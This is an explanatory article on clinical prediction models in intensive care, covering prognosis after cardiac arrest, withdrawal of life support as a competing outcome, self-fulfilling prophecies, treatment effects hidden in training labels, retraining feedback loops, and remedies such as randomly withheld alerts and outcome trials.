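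The patients with at most one recorded sign are more worrying. The paper's abstract gives 18–26% as their recovery rate, but in the table that figure covers all matched patients. Since nobody with two or more signs recovered, all the good outcomes came from the 148 Korean and 94 Italian patients with fewer than two, so their recovery rates were about 37% and 46%. Doctors may have withdrawn support for reasons that the matching didn't capture, which could explain some of the gap. But those hidden differences would have to be large to explain a gap between almost nobody recovering and more than a third.

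### How long to wait before giving a prognosis

The American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025), its guideline on care after cardiac arrest, recommends combining several tests and never relying on just one. It advises doctors to wait at least 72 hours after the patient has reached a normal temperature and stopped receiving sedatives, because cooling and sedation can distort the tests. For patients who were cooled, this usually means waiting at least five days after the arrest. *The neurological phoenix*, a review of the 2025 European guidelines, describes a similar rule, under which doctors assess patients at 72 hours or later, require at least two predictors that agree, and keep observing patients whose prognosis remains uncertain.

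In practice, doctors have often withdrawn life support sooner. At Elmer and colleagues' centre, half of the withdrawals for an expected poor neurological outcome came within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, and a quarter within 37 hours. Some trials now set stricter rules. The protocol *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* does not allow withdrawal for an expected poor outcome before the formal assessment, and the outside doctor who makes the assessment gives no recommendation about withdrawal.

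*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) shows that waiting can make tests less likely to wrongly suggest a poor outcome. The study followed 101 patients in Germany who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Among these 33, five of the 29 tested in the first week lacked eye reflexes (17%), and two of the 19 who had an EEG that week had a highly malignant result (11%). By day 14, using each patient's latest result, the counts were one of 33 and none of 20.

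One patient with two unfavourable signs in the first week also recovered, but none of the 16 who had two by day 14 did. With so few patients, the true recovery rate in that group could be above 10%. The safer rule also leaves most cases undecided, because fewer than a quarter of the patients with poor outcomes had two signs by day 14. The study excluded 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn support early. Their test results were worse on average, so the rule might settle more cases in an ordinary ICU.

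### Withdrawal as a separate outcome

A prediction model can separate deaths after withdrawal of support from other deaths, unlike BeneFitter, which had only two classes, death and survival. *Neurological Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data* (Shen, Elmer and Chen, 2023) used dynamic survival models with three competing events: waking, death despite continued support, and withdrawal of support. Of the 922 patients, 271 woke, 189 died despite support, 432 had support withdrawn, and 30 were still comatose when data collection ended.

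At each hour the model estimates *F*ⱼ(Δ), the probability that event *j* comes first and happens within the next Δ hours. Predicting withdrawal only describes what doctors tend to do, so Shen and colleagues calculate the chance of waking on the condition that support is never withdrawn:

*P*(wakes within Δ) = *F*_wake(Δ) ÷ [*F*_wake(∞) + *F*_death(∞)]

Suppose a hypothetical patient has a 20% chance of waking, a 20% chance of dying despite support and a 60% chance of having support withdrawn. The formula gives an eventual chance of waking of 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 50%. This is correct only if similar patients whose support was withdrawn would have woken as often as those whose support continued. Shen and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail badly. If doctors withdrew support from exactly those patients who could not recover, everyone else would wake, and the formula would give every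 patient a 100% chance of waking.

They therefore sketch an alternative:

*P*(wakes within Δ) = *F*_wake(Δ) + α × *F*_withdrawal(Δ)

where α is the share of patients with withdrawn support who would otherwise have woken. For the invented patient the result is 20% if α is 0, 35% if it is 0.25 and 80% if it is 1. The records can't reveal α, and the method assumes that it is the same for everyone. Lagebrant and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't: the share who would have recovered well was close to zero for patients with two unfavourable signs and perhaps 40% for the rest.

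Including withdrawal as an event improved the predictions. For predictions at hour 12 of waking or dying within 48 hours, a classical survival model had an AUROC of 0.921 with withdrawal as its own event and 0.887 when withdrawal counted only as the end of follow-up. The corresponding AUROCs for a neural network were 0.891 and 0.824. But Shen and colleagues could test the models only on patients who woke or died without withdrawal, so the AUROCs exclude nearly half the cohort, including the patients for whom a mistake would matter most. The models also used no more than the first 12 hours of EEG, days before the guidelines allow a prognosis.

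### A model can stay accurate and do harm

Hospitals usually monitor a model by checking whether it is still accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove that a model can pass this check while harming patients. In their example, a cancer centre wants to give fewer patients palliative radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours are expected to die soonest, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond best to it. They die sooner than such patients did before, which widens the survival gap between them and patients with slower-growing tumours. The model therefore distinguishes the two groups at least as well as it did before.

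The proof makes these assumptions:

- The model uses one yes-or-no feature that earlier treatment decisions ignored.
- Before the model arrived, the hospital treated either everyone or no one.
- Afterwards it treats only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

A hypothetical example shows how AUROC can move in the wrong direction. Each group has 100 patients, and the model predicts only which group a patient belongs to.

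| | Deaths, low-risk group | Deaths, high-risk group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 40 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Treatment withheld from the high-risk group | 40 | 80 | 0.71 |
| | | | |
| No one treated | 20 | 60 | 0.71 |
| Treatment given to the high-risk group | 20 | 30 | 0.57 |

Withholding the treatment causes 20 more deaths and raises the AUROC, while giving high-risk patients a different treatment prevents 30 deaths and lowers it. An ICU alarm that works resembles the second case, so a fall in AUROC after launch could mean that the alarm is working or that the model doesn't suit the hospital's patients. The AUROC alone isn't enough to determine which.

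Calibration, by contrast, worsens in both invented cases. A model calibrated on the earlier records predicts a 60% death rate for the high-risk group, but the rate becomes 80% in one case and 30% in the other. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model can remain calibrated after launch only if treatment didn't change or the change had no effect. A hospital that requires calibration to stay the same is therefore requiring a model that doesn't affect patients' outcomes. Poor calibration is still worth investigating because more deaths than predicted could be a sign of harm, although a new mix of patients or a new drug could also cause the mismatch.

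In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. No one knows how often this happens in intensive care. The proof doesn't cover ordinary ICU practice, where staff have always treated some patients and not others, and base decisions on dozens of measurements. But it does establish that a good AUROC after launch isn't enough to show that a model is safe.

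### Treatment hidden in the labels

Even without an alarm system, clinicians have always predicted trouble and tried to prevent it, so the data that researchers use to train a model already include the effects of treatment. If staff rescue a patient at hour 20, that patient's hourly labels are all zeros, the same as those of a patient who was never in danger.

Suppose 100 patients have falling blood pressure and rising lactate, and 60 of them would develop circulatory failure without early treatment. Staff treat 70 in time, which cuts those patients' risk from 60% to 20%.

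| | Patients | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated early | 70 | 14 | 20% |
| Not treated early | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 32 | 32% |

A model with no information on treatment learns that this pattern carries a 32% risk. That estimate is correct as long as staff keep treating seven in ten such patients, but it is far too low for an untreated patient. If the alarm threshold is 40%, the model raises no alarm for an untreated patient whose risk is 60%.

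Adding treatment to the inputs separates treated from untreated patients but can mislead in another way. The model now gives treated patients a risk of 20%, which is low only because of the treatment. A doctor might assume that such a patient is safe and reduce the drug or move the patient to an ordinary ward. Staff also tend to treat the sickest patients first, as in the studies of antibiotic timing, so the model may associate the treatment with higher risk.

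The definition of the event can limit the problem. The circEWS definition includes the use of drugs that support the circulation, so those drugs can't hide the event, but fluids given early enough still can. Kim and colleagues' septic shock system had the same problem, because a prevented shock and a false alarm look the same in the record.

Treatment can also create a sepsis label, because the label depends partly on whether the patient received antibiotics and had cultures taken. If a false alarm prompts clinicians to order both, and the patient's SOFA score then rises for an unrelated reason, the patient is labeled as having sepsis and the alarm may count as correct. An effective sepsis alert could therefore look less accurate than it is because it prevented organ failure, or more accurate because it prompted cultures and antibiotics.

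### Retraining on records that the alarms have changed

Hospitals retrain models because patients and practice change. If the old model's alarms have influenced treatment, the new training data include their effects. In an invented example, a group of patients has a 60% risk of an event, which falls to 30% if an alarm prompts treatment, and the alarm threshold is 40%.

| | Estimated risk | Alarm? | Share who have the event |
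|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | yes | 30% |
| After one retraining | 30% | no | 60% |
| After two retrainings | 60% | yes | 30% |

When a hospital repeatedly replaces a risk score that staff already act on, every second model can fail to warn anybody, even if each fits its training data perfectly. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse this problem mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They show that a new score is miscalibrated when it replaces one that was already driving interventions, and that repeated updates of this kind can worsen performance even as the methods for fitting the model improve.

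Errors can also settle at a fixed level rather than oscillating. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommender system in which each positive decision makes the predicted outcome 20% more likely and each negative one makes it 20% less likely. The model started out unbiased, but with repeated retraining its estimates drifted away from people's underlying probabilities. After about 10,000 steps, the error levelled off at around +0.2 for one group and −0.2 for the other. A check against recorded outcomes would not have found this error, because the model predicted those outcomes well. Decisions in this simulation made the predictions come true, which is closer to withdrawing life support from a patient who is predicted to die than to an alarm that prompts preventive treatment.

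Neither result comes from hospital data, and the size of the effect in an ICU depends on how much the predictions change care. A decision to withdraw life support settles the outcome. Sepsis alerts have a much weaker influence. In SCREEN, visible alerts raised the share of flagged patients who got new antibiotics by less than nine percentage points. One round of retraining would probably distort a sepsis model only slightly, but the distortion could be larger after many rounds or with a very effective alarm.

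### Remedies and what they cost

At a minimum, a hospital should record who saw each alert, what they did and when, and, if they decided not to act, why. After cardiac arrest, the record should also include whether death followed withdrawal of life support and which test results led to that decision. Without these details, nobody can separate deaths as Shen and colleagues did. Keeping these records takes staff time, and they will have gaps, since staff never evaluated about one in nine TREWS alerts. Even a complete record can't show whether a treated patient would have had the event without the alert.

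Researchers can also train the model to predict the risk of circulatory failure in the next six hours under a stated treatment policy, such as "if staff start no new treatment" or "if staff continue the current drugs", rather than the risk under whatever treatment patients happen to receive. In the invented example of hidden treatment, such a model would give 60% without early treatment and 20% with it, and the difference would be the estimated benefit of treating early. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such models when the aim is to improve treatment decisions.

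Models that predict how a patient would do with or without a treatment are harder to build. The record has to contain the important reasons why staff treated one patient and not another, or the model will confuse the effect of treatment with the severity of illness. There must also be comparable patients who did not get the treatment. For someone in deep shock there may be none, because nobody leaves such a patient untreated. For comatose patients, hospitals that don't withdraw life support can provide a comparison group, but their patients and care may differ in other ways. Expert judgement is another substitute, but it is slow. Elmer and colleagues needed 1,032 hours of experts' time, about 43 minutes per case.

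Withholding some alerts at random gives cleaner data. The model still calculates a score for every patient, but staff don't see the alert for, say, one patient in ten. Researchers can use records from this group to measure how accurate the model is when nobody acts on its alerts, and to retrain it. They can also compare this group with the other patients to measure how much the alerts help.

If the alarms work, withholding them harms some patients. In the example with 100 correct warnings, withholding ten would lead to about four more failures. The data also accumulate slowly, because only a tenth of the patients contribute. Nurses who see alerts for some patients may become more watchful with the others, which would hide part of the benefit. Randomising whole units avoids this but requires more patients. Staff still give patients whose alerts are withheld their usual care, so a model trained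 on these patients predicts risk under that care, not risk without treatment. Randomly assigning withdrawal of life support would raise much greater ethical problems, which is why Lagebrant and colleagues used matching.

The most direct remedy is to judge the model by what happens to patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European regulators for focusing on predictive performance when describing how to monitor models after launch. They want hospitals to track changes in treatment and outcomes, and they think the best test is a trial that gives randomly chosen care-givers access to the model. Simple before-and-after comparisons are cheaper but have the same weakness as the COMPOSER and RWJBarnabas studies.

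A trial of whether an alert reduces deaths has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%, it needs roughly 14,000 patients in each group, and more if it randomises whole units. A 24-bed ICU with an average stay of three days and no empty beds admits about 2,900 patients a year, so it would need more than nine years to run the trial alone. By then the hospital would probably have replaced the model. Researchers can instead enrol patients at many hospitals, or use a more common outcome, such as organ failure, if the alert doesn't change how often staff test for it. After cardiac arrest, continued support can lead to survival with severe disability, so researchers have to follow patients for at least several months and assess how well they function, as well as counting deaths at discharge.
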